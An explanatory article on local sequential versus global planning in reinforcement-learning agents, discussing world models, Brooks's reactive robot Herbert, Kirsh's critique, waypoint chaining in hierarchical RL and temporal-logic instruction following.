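# Local Sequential Planning and Global Planning in Goal-Directed Reinforcement Learning Agents

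## Two ways of planning, and what counts as a world model

Local sequential planning and global planning are two ways for an agent to pursue a goal made up of several sub-goals. An agent that plans locally pursues one sub-goal at a time, guided by what it can perceive, and turns to the next only when it has finished. It does not consider how reaching one sub-goal affects its chances of reaching the next. An agent that plans globally predicts the later consequences of each available course of action and chooses by comparing them.

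The distinction bears on an old dispute in artificial intelligence about whether capable behaviour needs an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, because the world is its own best model and an agent can do well by perceiving and responding to it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model, whatever its design or training. How far the two positions conflict depends on what the agent has to do and what counts as a model.

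### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. The *transition function*, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the action a. When a robot pushes a stiff door, the function might assign a probability of 0.8 to the door being open a moment later and 0.2 to its staying shut.

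A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has observed, and its goal, to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of observations and actions so far and the task g. A policy that takes the goal as an input is *goal-conditioned*. A robot with such a policy may act differently in the same spot when its goal changes, with no retraining. The simplest policies respond to *reactive cues*, things the agent perceives now that trigger its next action without any prediction, such as a light that a robot steers towards.

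A *model-based* agent learns or receives an estimate of the transition function and uses it to choose actions. A *model-free* agent is neither given a model nor explicitly trained to learn one. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, distinguish the two by what they store. Model-based learning stores one-step predictions and strings them together at the moment of choice. The model-free methods discussed in the paper store a running estimate of long-run reward, so they need no further simulation when choosing. One such estimate is the *Q-value*, the total future reward an agent expects from taking a given action in a given state. The term "model-free" describes only how an agent is trained, not what has formed inside it by the end of training.

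A *sequential goal* is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The agent satisfies an *either-or goal* (called a composite or disjunctive goal in the formal literature) by completing any one of several sequential goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot facing a broken machine. It can carry out a fixed series of repair steps, all of which must succeed, or it can find an engineer and raise the alarm. Finding an engineer is the better choice if the repair is difficult, but the repair may be better if engineers are hard to find. *Goal depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence that a goal contains, so if the repair takes six steps, the robot's goal has a depth of six.

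Richens and colleagues measure an agent's competence at such goals by comparing it with the best possible agent. If the best policy achieves a goal with probability p, an agent with *failure rate* δ achieves it with probability at least (1 − δ)p. An agent is *myopic* if it is competent only at goals whose success or failure is determined by the next state.

### A lamp and a dock

Suppose a robot must touch either of two lamps and then reach its dock. The near lamp is 2 steps away behind a one-way door, and from there the robot reaches the dock with probability 0.2. The far lamp is 5 steps away, and from there the robot reaches the dock with probability 0.9. The robot is certain to reach whichever lamp it heads for, and it has no deadline.

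The local agent's current sub-goal is to touch a lamp. The near lamp is the stronger cue, so the agent goes there, touches it, and only then starts looking for the dock. It succeeds 20% of the time. The global agent works out where each lamp leads before moving, walks the three extra steps, and succeeds 90% of the time. In the terms above, the robot has an either-or goal of depth 2 (near lamp then dock, or far lamp then dock), and the local agent's shortfall is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78 of the best achievable. The local agent chooses a lamp without taking the next trip into account, though it is not myopic, since it can cross a room to reach a lamp.

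Without the one-way door, if the robot can undo every move and no move fails, both agents succeed every time. Working through the list in order is enough for the local agent to succeed, though it may take a longer route than it needs to.

Foresight can matter even when every action is reversible. Richens and colleagues study environments in which an agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. The agent can still fail a goal, because the goal may require a particular outcome on the next step.

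A third robot has run the original errand many times. It has no record of doors or corridors, but it has stored the share of past trials with each lamp that ended at the dock, 0.2 for the near lamp and 0.9 for the far one. (If docking earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything, these are estimates of Q-values.) This stored-value agent simulates nothing. It compares the two numbers, walks to the far lamp, and succeeds 90% of the time, so an observer could not tell it from the global agent.

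The two agents respond differently if the one-way door is moved behind the far lamp, so that the far lamp now leads to the dock with probability 0.1 and the near lamp with probability 0.9. Once the global agent has discovered the change and corrected that part of its model, its next calculation favours the near lamp. The stored-value agent can observe the door's new position and still choose the far lamp, because its two stored values contain no information about the door. It has to go to the far lamp and fail repeatedly before its choice changes. If each trial moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the result, the expected value after n trials is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ, which takes 20 trials to fall below the 0.2 stored for the near lamp. Over 20 trips, the stored-value agent docks about twice by going to the far lamp, while the global agent docks about 18 times by going to the near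 lamp.

| | Door behind the near lamp | Every move reversible | Door behind the far lamp, first trial after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local agent | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| Global agent, aware of the change | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Stored-value agent | 90% | 100% | 10% |

The stored-value agent can find it harder to discover a change for the better than a change for the worse. If somebody removes the original door, the near lamp becomes a safe choice, but the agent keeps going to the far lamp, and each trip confirms that lamp's stored value of 0.9. The near lamp's old value of 0.2 stays on record indefinitely unless the agent sometimes tries that lamp despite its lower value.

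Psychologists have long used changes of this kind to study animals, following a logic that Russek and colleagues trace to Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rodents. In their simulated version of his detour task, an agent learns the shortest path to a reward, a barrier then blocks that path, and the test is whether the agent immediately takes the best remaining route. An agent with a one-step model does so as soon as it has learned about the barrier. A model-free agent generally has to experience whole trajectories from the starting point to the changed spot first. Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, not in speed of learning. They also set out to show that some flexible behaviour, which researchers have traditionally taken as evidence of an internal model, could come from mechanisms that fall short of full model-based calculation.

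### Three separate questions

The three robots pull apart questions that are easy to run together:

- Does the task require knowledge of consequences?
- Does the agent contain that knowledge?
- Does the agent use it to simulate, by running through possible futures before it acts?

When every move is reversible, success requires no foresight. When the door is behind the near lamp, the local agent does badly, but even then the agent itself doesn't need foresight to succeed. A robot with the fixed rule "always go to the far lamp" would succeed 90% of the time without knowing anything about consequences, because whoever wrote the rule had already considered them. In the last column of the table, the local agent does as well as the global one by luck, because the nearest lamp happens to be the good one. A single task therefore hardly ever requires the agent itself to know about consequences. The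 need arises when one agent has to do well at many goals, or with the doors in many different places, so that no fixed habit covers them all. This is why the theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns competence across a whole set of goals.

An agent can contain more or less information about the consequences of its actions. The stored-value agent contains some, since its two numbers are accurate for this errand in this building, but much less than a transition function. A 0.9 might come from one risky step or from two steps that each succeed about 95% of the time. Both numbers are also useless if the robot has to go to a charging point instead of the dock. An agent that stores values for a great many goals contains much more information, but it is harder to determine how much of the transition function could be recovered from those values.

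Behaviour is least informative about whether the agent simulates. The global agent and the stored-value agent act identically until the door moves, although only one of them simulates. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

### World models, planners and maps

A *world model* is an approximation of the transition function, whether the agent stores it explicitly or someone can recover it from the agent's behaviour or values. Richens and colleagues also require each estimated probability to lie within some ε of the true one. One-step predictions are enough in principle, because the agent can combine them to predict longer sequences. The robot can multiply its probability of getting from the lamp to the corridor by its probability of getting from the corridor to the dock to find its chance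 of arriving by that route. If there are several routes, it adds their probabilities.

In practice, models break down when their predictions are chained together. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, distinguish a predictor, which is accurate a step or so ahead, from a simulator, whose predictions stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and obey the laws of the domain. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 50 steps of a run right only about 60% of the time.

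Chu and colleagues call a world model descriptive, because it approximates how states change under actions, and a planner normative, because it picks actions to serve an objective. A weather emulator can be an excellent world model with no planner attached. Distinguishing the two helps in finding faults. Suppose a robot with both still walks to the near lamp in the original building. Its model may have the wrong value for the door, 0.95 instead of 0.2, in which case the model needs correcting. Or the model may be right and the planner may rank routes by length, in which case the planner needs changing.

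Planners can also improve independently of their world models. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes RP1, a neural planner that learns to revise a candidate series of actions. In three test domains, RP1 matched or beat the strongest existing planners while running its world model 9 times per decision, compared with 9,000 times for the strongest competing method.

The other distinction is between a representation of the current state and a model of dynamics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) treats these as separate components, one describing the environment as it is now and the other describing how it changes under actions. Plenty of research uses "world model" for the state representation alone. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) does so deliberately and leaves the effects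 of actions to future work. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network represents its position on a simplified floor plan. A robot could have a perfect floor plan, with itself and both lamps marked on it, without representing that the door locks behind it.

Zhu sorts the classical problems of control by whether the agent can observe the state directly and whether it knows the dynamics. If a robot is lost in a building but knows exactly how the building works, it must estimate its location from what it has seen and done. A robot that can see everything but doesn't know what the doors do must learn the dynamics. Comparing possible futures requires both the current state and the dynamics, because a simulation starts from a state and uses the dynamics to predict what follows. But only the dynamics determine how those futures differ depending on the robot's actions.

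Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence of a world model. Li and colleagues look for a model inside the network and do not accept perfect performance as proof of one. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues look only at the policy. By their test, a table that listed a good enough action for every history and every goal would contain a world model, because their procedure could compute the transition probabilities from it. The two views are compatible, since Li and colleagues want to know how the system works and Richens and colleagues want to know what information it must hold. The second test is the relevant one for determining what an agent contains, but it does not settle whether the agent simulates.

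The term "world model" is used even more loosely outside these papers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It discusses a taxonomy by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that divides world models into renderers (which generate images), simulators (which predict changes of state), and planners (which propose actions). If a planner counts as a world model, then planning requires a world model by definition. Chu and colleagues separate the two, so whether planning requires a world model remains a question to investigate.

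### Other uses of "local" and "global"

"Local sequential planning" and "global planning", as defined above, are not standard terms, and even the meaning of "planning" varies from field to field. A widely used textbook definition, which McGill University (2026) reproduces in its course slides, covers any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. By that definition, an agent that acts only on cues does not plan.

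The influential *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) uses "local" and "global" in almost the opposite way, to describe how an algorithm stores its solutions. A local solution is temporary and covers only some states, such as the results of simulating forward from the agent's current state. A global solution is permanent and covers all states. The paper defines planning as using a model with only a local solution, and model-free reinforcement learning as using a global solution without a model. By these definitions, the global agent in the lamp example has a *local* solution, because it simulates afresh from its current position and then discards the results. An agent like the stored-value robot would have a *global* solution once it had learned values for every state.

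Roboticists use "global" and "local" for two layers of a single navigation system. A global planner searches a coarse map for a route to the destination. A local planner turns the next stretch of that route into motion, steering around obstacles as they appear. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the local planner uses the latest observations and a model of the robot, so "local" does not mean model-free here. According to *Decremental Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (2025), global planners often treat the robot as a point that can move in any direction, which keeps the long search computationally manageable. The resulting path can lead a real robot into a narrow, twisting passage that its local planner cannot get it through.

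Researchers who study language-model agents also use these terms in another way. In *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "global planner" for a model that reads the task and writes a whole plan before a second model, the executor, takes its first action. Local planning is the agent's reasoning between actions. Their planner, EAGLET, raised the average score of a small executor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 39.5 to 59.4 across three sets of simulated tasks, and that of GPT-5 from 84.5 to 88.1. They train the planner on whether its plans improve the executor's results, but that training doesn't require it to predict the outcomes of alternative plans and compare them. For example, a model could write the complete plan "Touch the nearest lamp, then go to the dock" before the robot moves, and the robot would still end up behind the one-way door.

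## Herbert, a robot that collected cans without a map

In the 1980s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Herbert, a mobile robot that collected drink cans from around their laboratory. For each can, Herbert had to complete a sequence of sub-goals: find the can, reach it, grip it and carry it to a home location. It had no map of the laboratory, no detailed description of a can and no plan. This strongly supports the view that an agent can complete such a sequence without a world model.

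*A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Jonathan Connell, 1988) describes how the arm worked. Connell's later report on the whole robot, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989), adds that Herbert located cans with a laser rangefinder and found its way home with a compass and an array of proximity sensors.

Herbert ran on Rodney Brooks's *subsumption architecture*, in which many small programs, called behaviours, run side by side and each links a few sensors to a few motors. A conventional robot of the period instead used one program to build a model of its surroundings from sensor readings and a second to plan with that model. Herbert's arm had 15 behaviours, and the whole robot had more than 40. The behaviours had a fixed order of priority. If two sent conflicting commands to the same motor, the higher-priority one controlled it until it stopped sending commands, and then control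 returned to the other.

### How one behaviour set off the next

No part of Herbert's program contained the list of sub-goals. The order came from the way each action changed what the sensors picked up:

1. The robot detects a can, drives until the can is within the arm's reach, and stops.
2. One behaviour blocks all arm commands if the base has moved recently. After the base has stood still for a while, the block lapses. The hand rises from its travelling position to near the top of its range and then descends.
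3. If the fingertips touch a surface, the hand bounces up, then moves forward and slightly down until it touches again. In this way it hops along a tabletop.
4. Two infrared beams cross about two inches in front of the hand. If either beam detects something, the hand moves forward. If there is an object at the crossing point, the hand moves straight up. Together these two rules carry the hand just over the top of a can and then forward, so that the can passes between the fingers.
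5. The can interrupts another beam, which runs between the fingers. The hand closes, and the arm freezes to give the slow fingers time to grip.
6. Whenever the hand is stationary anywhere except its parking place, one behaviour lifts it almost to the top of its range and pulls it straight back. Another then parks it.
7. A further behaviour blocks the wheels while the arm is out. Once the arm is parked, the robot can drive home.

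In step 6, the behaviour that closes the fingers sends no message to the behaviours that retract the arm. They respond only to the arm having stopped, so the arm comes back in the same way whether or not it has caught a can. Connell originally wrote the parking behaviour as a safety reflex for an arm that was stuck or had reached its limit. Since the arm also stops during a grip, the same reflex could bring back the can. He calls this communication "through the world", and points out that a designer can add another reason to retract, or another way of retracting, without rewiring anything else.

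Herbert kept very little internal state. Some behaviours had timers, so the hand kept moving forward briefly after the infrared beams lost an object. The arm's controller needed only seven yes-or-no facts about the hand's position: four to place it relative to the parking spot, and three for the top, inner and outer edges of its range. It moved the hand in eight directions. None of this state recorded where cans had been or predicted the result of a movement.

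Connell reports that the controller worked on the physical robot and could collect cans from a variety of surfaces, on the floor and on tables. He gives no success rate and no comparison with a robot that planned, so his account is evidence that the method can work, but it doesn't show how reliably. The hand closed on anything that came between its fingers and opened whenever something pushed the wrist upwards. The opening reflex let Herbert set a can down on a table, but it also released the can if its base caught on an obstacle. In an earlier version of the architecture, each behaviour sent its command only once, so the command was permanently lost if a higher-priority behaviour still controlled the line at that moment. Connell fixed this serious bug by having behaviours repeat their commands continuously.

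The claim that Herbert managed without foresight needs qualifying, because Connell had considered in advance how the robot's grip would affect its next step. The arm could often reach beyond the rectangle in which Connell let it work, but from out there it could not rise straight up to the full height. If it gripped a can too far away, it could not carry out the lift in step 6. Connell therefore added a behaviour that stops the arm at the far edge of the rectangle, so that the arm can retract after every grip without Herbert having to plan for it.

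### Brooks's argument

Brooks made the general case in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), where he advised using "the world as its own best model". A robot that relies on an internal model has to build it from sensor readings and revise it every time somebody moves a can, whereas a robot that looks again gets the current position directly. Connell makes the same point about the arm. A robot with a complete model would use it to measure the can's height and distance from the hand, so it may as well measure the real can. A robot without a model also doesn't need to merge its sensor readings into one picture. One of Herbert's behaviours used infrared to avoid objects in front of the hand, another used the fingertip switches to avoid jamming the fingers into the table, and nobody had to calibrate the two sets of sensors against each other.

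The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, who disagreed with Brooks, carefully stated Brooks's position in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). On this view, the world offers far more information for guiding action than researchers had assumed, and an agent needs to sample only a small part of it. The hard problem is deciding which behaviour should take control at each moment. If the designer solves this, the robot will act as though it were choosing among goals, even though it never predicts the effects of its behaviours.

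Brooks meant this to apply well beyond insects and simple robots. In a retrospective on his paper, Jordanous (2020) describes Brooks's belief that the evolution of human intelligence should guide the development of AI, with layers of reactive behaviour replacing explicit representations. Kirsh asks whether 97% of human activity is free of concepts and driven by mechanisms that people share with insects. Herbert is good evidence that one useful errand needs no model, but much weaker evidence about the rest of what people do. Kirsh's reply concentrates on that other activity.

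### Reactive planning and classical planning

Herbert was part of a wider movement called reactive planning. *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning* (Hexmoor and Nute, 1992) reports that all such systems decided on one action at a time and made no predictions about what would be true afterwards. Without predictions, a system cannot detect that its plan has failed, so it never has to replan. If a can rolls away from Herbert's hand, the sensor readings change and a different behaviour takes over.

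The older approach, classical planning, described each action by its preconditions and effects, and searched for a series of actions that would reach the goal. Classical planners worked out the whole plan before the first move and assumed that only the agent would change the world in the meantime. That assumption fails constantly in a busy laboratory, which was much of the appeal of having a robot react to its surroundings instead of planning ahead.

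Many classical planners also assumed that sub-goals are independent and can be achieved in any order, which Hexmoor and Nute call the linearity assumption. This assumption can fail with only three toy blocks. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that starts with "A on B" removes C and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can move B. A planner that starts with "B on C" leaves A under both other blocks. The efficient solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which requires considering the two sub-goals together. So a system can predict the effects of every action and still plan badly because it treats its sub-goals too independently. With toy blocks, this only wastes a few moves, because the planner can undo all of them.

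### Kirsh's reply

Kirsh accepts that an agent can accomplish a lot by following cues, and gives the jigsaw puzzle as an example, which he describes as "perceptually hard but intellectually simple". Whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the part of the puzzle already assembled. A correct placement never spoils a later one, and there are no dead ends, so the player doesn't need to look ahead. If several pieces look plausible, the player can try one, and the way it fails to fit shows which feature to look for.

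In general, he argues, an agent can rely on cues only if it can perceive enough of them from where it stands and if they pick out actions with "no irreversibly bad downstream effects". He lists kinds of activity that fall outside these limits. Some involve others whose behaviour the agent must predict. Some involve events it cannot sense, such as a future danger that calls for precautions. He also includes following recipes and advice that someone else has written from a different point of view, and solving problems such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot.

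Making tea combines both kinds of activity. The tea-maker can pour and stir by responding to cues, but also has to provide enough water, cups and biscuits for guests who may be in another room. Even where to put the first cup on the tray depends on how many items are still to come and whether the pile will stay stable on the walk to the parlour.

Kirsh also questions how far an agent can rely on undoing its mistakes. Brooks's approach assumes a benign world, where a bad move rarely leaves the robot unable to carry on from its new position or go back. But to reverse even a physically reversible move, the robot must remember its path and recognise landmarks from behind after seeing them only from the front. Many animals solve this problem by scent, and people sometimes leave markers. Without scent or markers, the robot needs a record of the place that does not depend on the angle of view.

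Kirsh's argument only partly addresses whether agents need world models. It concerns concepts, and he acknowledges that remembering similar cases or taking advice can depend on concepts without any articulated model of the world. Several of his examples therefore show a need for memory, or for a more abstract description of objects, rather than for a transition function. Only the tea tray and the precautions depend on consequences. He also relies on examples and intuitions. Brooks held that consulting organised memories takes too long for most real-world action, and Kirsh concedes that nobody could settle this without knowing how long a given creature takes to consult its memory. A formal argument came only with the theorem of Richens and colleagues.

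### Answers from the reactive side

Brooks (1991) argued in *Intelligence Without Reason* that the design of ordinary computers had shaped AI's conventional models of thought, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. Even if he was right, this does not explain how a robot without foresight would load a tea tray.

Other researchers addressed the problem more directly by doing the predicting in advance. Marcel Schoppers's "universal plans", as Hexmoor and Nute describe them, were decision trees that a program built by working backwards from the goal. The tree covered every possible situation, so the agent only had to look up the current one. Mark Drummond's system projected the results of actions ahead of time and turned them into rules that steered the agent away from undesirable states. Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein designed reactive circuits with internal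 states, which let an agent's choice depend on more than its latest observation.

Like the fixed rule "always go to the far lamp", these systems rely on consequences worked out beforehand. Kirsh had allowed for this possibility but objected to the amount of work it would take. A table specifying how a robot should grasp an object according to its shape, hardness, smoothness and weight needs 10,000 entries if each property has ten values, and a fifth such property would raise that to 100,000. A table of responses grows similarly when the future branches in complicated ways. Hexmoor and Nute concluded that no single approach suited every situation, and proposed agents that could both react and plan.

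### When cues are enough

Herbert's errand had four features that made cues sufficient. Removing any of them causes trouble, as the lamp-and-dock example showed for a one-way door.

| What the task allows | In Herbert's errand | A change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The target is perceptible | Sensors detect the can from the base and again from the hand | The can is in a closed cupboard |
| Moves are reversible | The arm retracts and the robot can drive away | The can stands beyond a ledge that the robot cannot climb back up |
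| Mistakes are cheap | After a missed grip, the arm comes back empty | Full glasses stand among the cans |
| The next step does not depend on how the last one was completed | Every permitted grip leaves the arm able to retract | The place where the robot leaves one can limits where the next can go |

A designer can often repair the first three by adding a sensor or behaviour, such as a reflex that stops the wheels at a ledge, but the last is harder to repair. Suppose Herbert's home has a bin with two slots. The left slot accepts red or green cans, the right slot accepts red or blue ones, each holds a single can, and cans can't be removed. Herbert arrives with a red can. The next can is in another room and is equally likely to be green or blue. The red can has to go in the right slot if the next can is green and in the left slot if it is blue.

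Herbert cannot tell the two cases apart at the bin. A robot that always uses the nearer slot will place both cans half the time. Better sensors at the bin would not help, but a robot that had already seen the second can, and worked out which slot that can would need, would succeed every time.

The designer could still make the reactive method work by giving Herbert one bit of memory and a rule to put the red can on the right after seeing a green one. But if the slots later accept different colours, the designer has to write a new rule.

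## Agents that follow a list of sub-goals

Unlike Herbert, many later agents follow a list of sub-goals. For example, an agent crossing a building receives a series of waypoints, heads for the first, and turns to the second when it arrives. This is the simplest form of local sequential planning. It breaks down when the way the agent completes one step determines whether it can complete the next, as in Herbert's errand with the two-slot bin.

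### A planner and a policy

Agents that follow a list of sub-goals use hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits control between two levels. The upper level is a planner that takes the current state and the final goal and returns a list of sub-goals. The lower level is a goal-conditioned policy that directs the agent to the first sub-goal. Once the agent reaches it, the planner makes a new list from the agent's new state and gives the policy the first sub-goal on that list.

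The split exists because learned policies are usually good at reaching nearby goals and bad at reaching distant ones. An agent that receives reward only on arrival hardly ever reaches a distant goal by trial and error, so it has little to learn from. With waypoints, the policy only has to reach nearby goals.

Some planners search a graph of places for the shortest path. Others are learned policies that are rewarded when their waypoints bring the agent to the final goal. A graph of places is a coarse world model because it records which places lead to which, so the agent as a whole may use a model even if the policy that moves it is model-free.

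### Failure at the handover

A waypoint usually specifies only part of a state, such as a position on the floor, and leaves out heading, speed and posture. The agent can reach the same waypoint in several states, and from some of them it can't reach the next waypoint. In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) call this the chaining problem. One of their test cases is a simulated car that moves forward at a constant speed and can only steer. If it drives straight at a waypoint beside a turning, it may arrive too late to turn.

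The usual training method encourages this. Reinforcement learning normally applies a *discount factor*, which shrinks a reward by a fixed proportion for every step of delay. Suppose the factor is 0.98. The straight route takes 10 steps and leaves the car facing a wall, while a wider route takes 12 steps and lets the car reach the second waypoint 10 steps later. If the task ends at the first waypoint, the straight route is worth 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, and the wider one 0.98¹², or about 0.78, so the policy correctly learns to drive straight. If the second waypoint counts too, the wider route is worth 0.98¹² + 0.98²², or about 1.43, while the straight one is still worth about 0.82.

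A planner could avoid the problem by specifying complete states, including every joint angle and velocity. But policies have trouble reaching states that precisely, and a user may care only about where the robot ends up. Other methods adjust the list instead, by replanning often or by proposing only waypoints that the existing policy can chain together. Serris and colleagues object that this confines the agent to routes that a one-goal policy can manage. The restriction matters little for a simulated ant, because its body is stable however it arrives, but a simulated humanoid can reach the right spot in a posture from which it cannot continue walking.

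### Giving the policy a second goal

Serris and colleagues changed the policy's task so that later waypoints count. Alexandre Chenu and colleagues had earlier done this for a single fixed list, by telling the policy how far along the list it was. Serris and colleagues' method covers lists that vary with the starting point and the final goal.

The first version of the paper, by Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2025), sets out two Markov decision processes. (A Markov decision process is a formal description of a task, consisting of its states, actions, transition function and rewards.) Each gives the policy a second goal alongside the current one, and each pays a reward of 1 for every waypoint the agent reaches. They differ in the second goal and in how the current goal switches:

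- In one process, the policy receives the current waypoint and the final goal. When the agent reaches the waypoint, the planner supplies the next one on the way to the final goal.
- In the other, the policy receives the next two waypoints, A and B. When the agent reaches A, B becomes the current goal. In use, the planner then adds the following waypoint, so the policy works with A and B, then B and C, and so on down the list.

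The second goal has to be part of the policy's input. In the car's hallway, the best way to pass a waypoint depends on whether the route later turns left or right, and a policy that receives only the waypoint cannot distinguish the two cases. Reaching an intermediate waypoint also should not end the task, because otherwise no later reward would count.

The 2025 version trains these policies with TD3, and the 2026 version with a related algorithm called SAC. In both algorithms, one network (the critic) learns Q-values and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high Q-values. TD3 uses two critics and takes the lower of their estimates, because critics tend to be too optimistic. SAC adds a bonus for varied actions, which encourages exploration. Both algorithms are model-free. After each step, the critic moves its estimate towards

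r + γ · max Q(s′, b′, f, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, b′ is the current goal after any switch, f is the second goal, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If the task has ended, the second term is zero. At the moment the car reaches a waypoint, b′ is already the next waypoint, so the estimate includes the car's prospects of getting there from its present angle. Further updates carry that information back to the steering decisions several steps earlier.

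Both versions also use *hindsight relabelling*, which lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating it as a successful example of reaching somewhere else. Suppose the car aims for the left-hand corridor and ends up in the right-hand one. The method takes steps from that attempt and replaces the intended goals with places the car did reach, in the order it reached them. It then recalculates any goal switch to fit the new labels. In the 2026 experiments, the humanoid's success rate fell from 46% to 0 when the method did not relabel the current goal.

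### Results on driving, balancing and walking

The 2025 experiments covered two navigation tasks and a pole-balancing task, with 10 training runs per method. The 2026 version used 50 runs per method and added a walking humanoid. In *Dubins Hallway*, the car gets stuck if it hits a wall. In *SnakeMaze5*, a ball rolls through a winding maze, and Serris and colleagues doubled its top speed so that it had to brake before corners. In *GC-Cartpole*, a cart must move to a target position and stay there while balancing a pole. The humanoid must walk to a target and stay upright, using observations of 348 numbers.

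A hand-built planner supplied good waypoints in every case, so any failure to follow them came from the policy. The table gives final success rates from the 2026 version. Where every run reached 99% success, the number of training steps needed to reach it is in brackets.

| Task | Current waypoint only | Next two waypoints | Current waypoint and final goal | Final goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
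| Dubins Hallway | 20% | 100% (63,400) | 100% (124,700) | 86% |
| SnakeMaze5 | 98% (31,000) | 100% (20,700) | 94% (49,700) | 2% |
| GC-Cartpole | 99% (23,600) | 99% (53,000) | 78% | 93% (100,300) |
| Humanoid | 0% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The handover failure is clearest in the hallway, where the one-goal car succeeded 20% of the time although the planner's route was correct. In the 2025 version, the learned value rose towards 1 as the car approached a waypoint, and fell sharply to 0 only when the car arrived and it was too late to turn for the next one. The two-goal car's value was often above 1, which suggests that it included the rewards for both waypoints.

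In the other tasks, the agents differed more than their success rates show. In the maze, the one-goal ball reached waypoints at full speed and bounced off the walls. It took an average of 510 steps to finish, compared with 335 for the two-goal ball. In Cartpole, the one-goal agent learned more than twice as fast, but it slowed down before every waypoint because it had been rewarded in training for stopping at goals. The two-goal agent passed through waypoints with little braking.

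Agents that knew the current waypoint and the final goal did worse than agents that knew the next two waypoints. Serris and colleagues tested policies that received the current waypoint together with the second, third, fourth or last goal on the list. The humanoid succeeded 46% of the time with the second goal, 18% with either the third or the fourth, and 0% with the last. Their analysis of the hallway suggests that the critic had learned to count rewards from only the first few waypoints, so information about later goals helped little. Distant goals also vary more, which gives the policy more combinations to learn. In the maze, the difference disappeared after 10 million training steps, so there, at least, the agents differed in how quickly they learned. All the agents shared the same training settings, and tuning each one separately might have changed the gaps.

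Serris and colleagues show that preparing for the next two waypoints is not always enough. They use a small grid whose waypoints specify only the column, x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent starts in column 0 and can choose among several rows. The lowest useful row ends at column 2, the next at column 3, and only the top row reaches column 4. An agent that prepares for columns 1 and 2 takes the shortest way to both and gets stuck at column 2. An agent that prepares for all four takes the top row. An agent that prepares for any fixed number of waypoints short of the full list would get stuck in a large enough grid of the same kind.

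### Instructions in temporal logic

In these experiments each list was a simple sequence. Other researchers train agents to follow instructions in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for ordering events. Richens and colleagues also use LTL to express the goals in their theorem. It has operators for "eventually", "always", "next" and "until". For example, F(blue ∧ F green) means "eventually reach blue, and after that eventually reach green", and ¬blue U yellow means "avoid blue until you reach yellow". LTL can also express either-or goals.

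A standard algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, a diagram that tracks progress through the instruction. Every path through the diagram that satisfies the instruction gives a list of sub-goals, each with something to reach and possibly something to avoid. Because the automaton describes only the instruction, it shows that green must come after blue but not whether reaching blue makes green unreachable.

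*DeepLTL*, by Jackermeier and Abate (2024), gives the policy the whole list. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, reads the list backwards so that the earliest sub-goals, which matter most for the next action, come last. In training, the agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a random list, −1 for touching something it should avoid, and 0 otherwise. The lists start short and grow longer as the agent improves. If an instruction allows several lists, the agent follows the one with the highest learned value. For example, if it is told to reach green or yellow without touching blue, it should choose yellow if yellow is safer.

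Jackermeier and Abate compared DeepLTL with GCRL-LTL, whose policy receives one sub-goal at a time. On six tasks in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot drives among randomly placed coloured zones, DeepLTL succeeded 90–98% of the time and GCRL-LTL 85–89%. DeepLTL also needed 23–42% fewer steps. If the task is to reach blue and then green, an agent given only the first sub-goal may go to the nearest blue zone and end up far from green, whereas one that is also given the second can choose a blue zone on the way to green.

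### The case for one sub-goal at a time

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue for giving the policy only the current sub-goal rather than a list. Their method, GenZ-LTL, uses an automaton to produce the sub-goals. They point out that DeepLTL trains on lists up to a certain length, so longer lists are unfamiliar and it performs worse on them. GenZ-LTL avoids this problem because its policy never receives a list, however long the instruction is.

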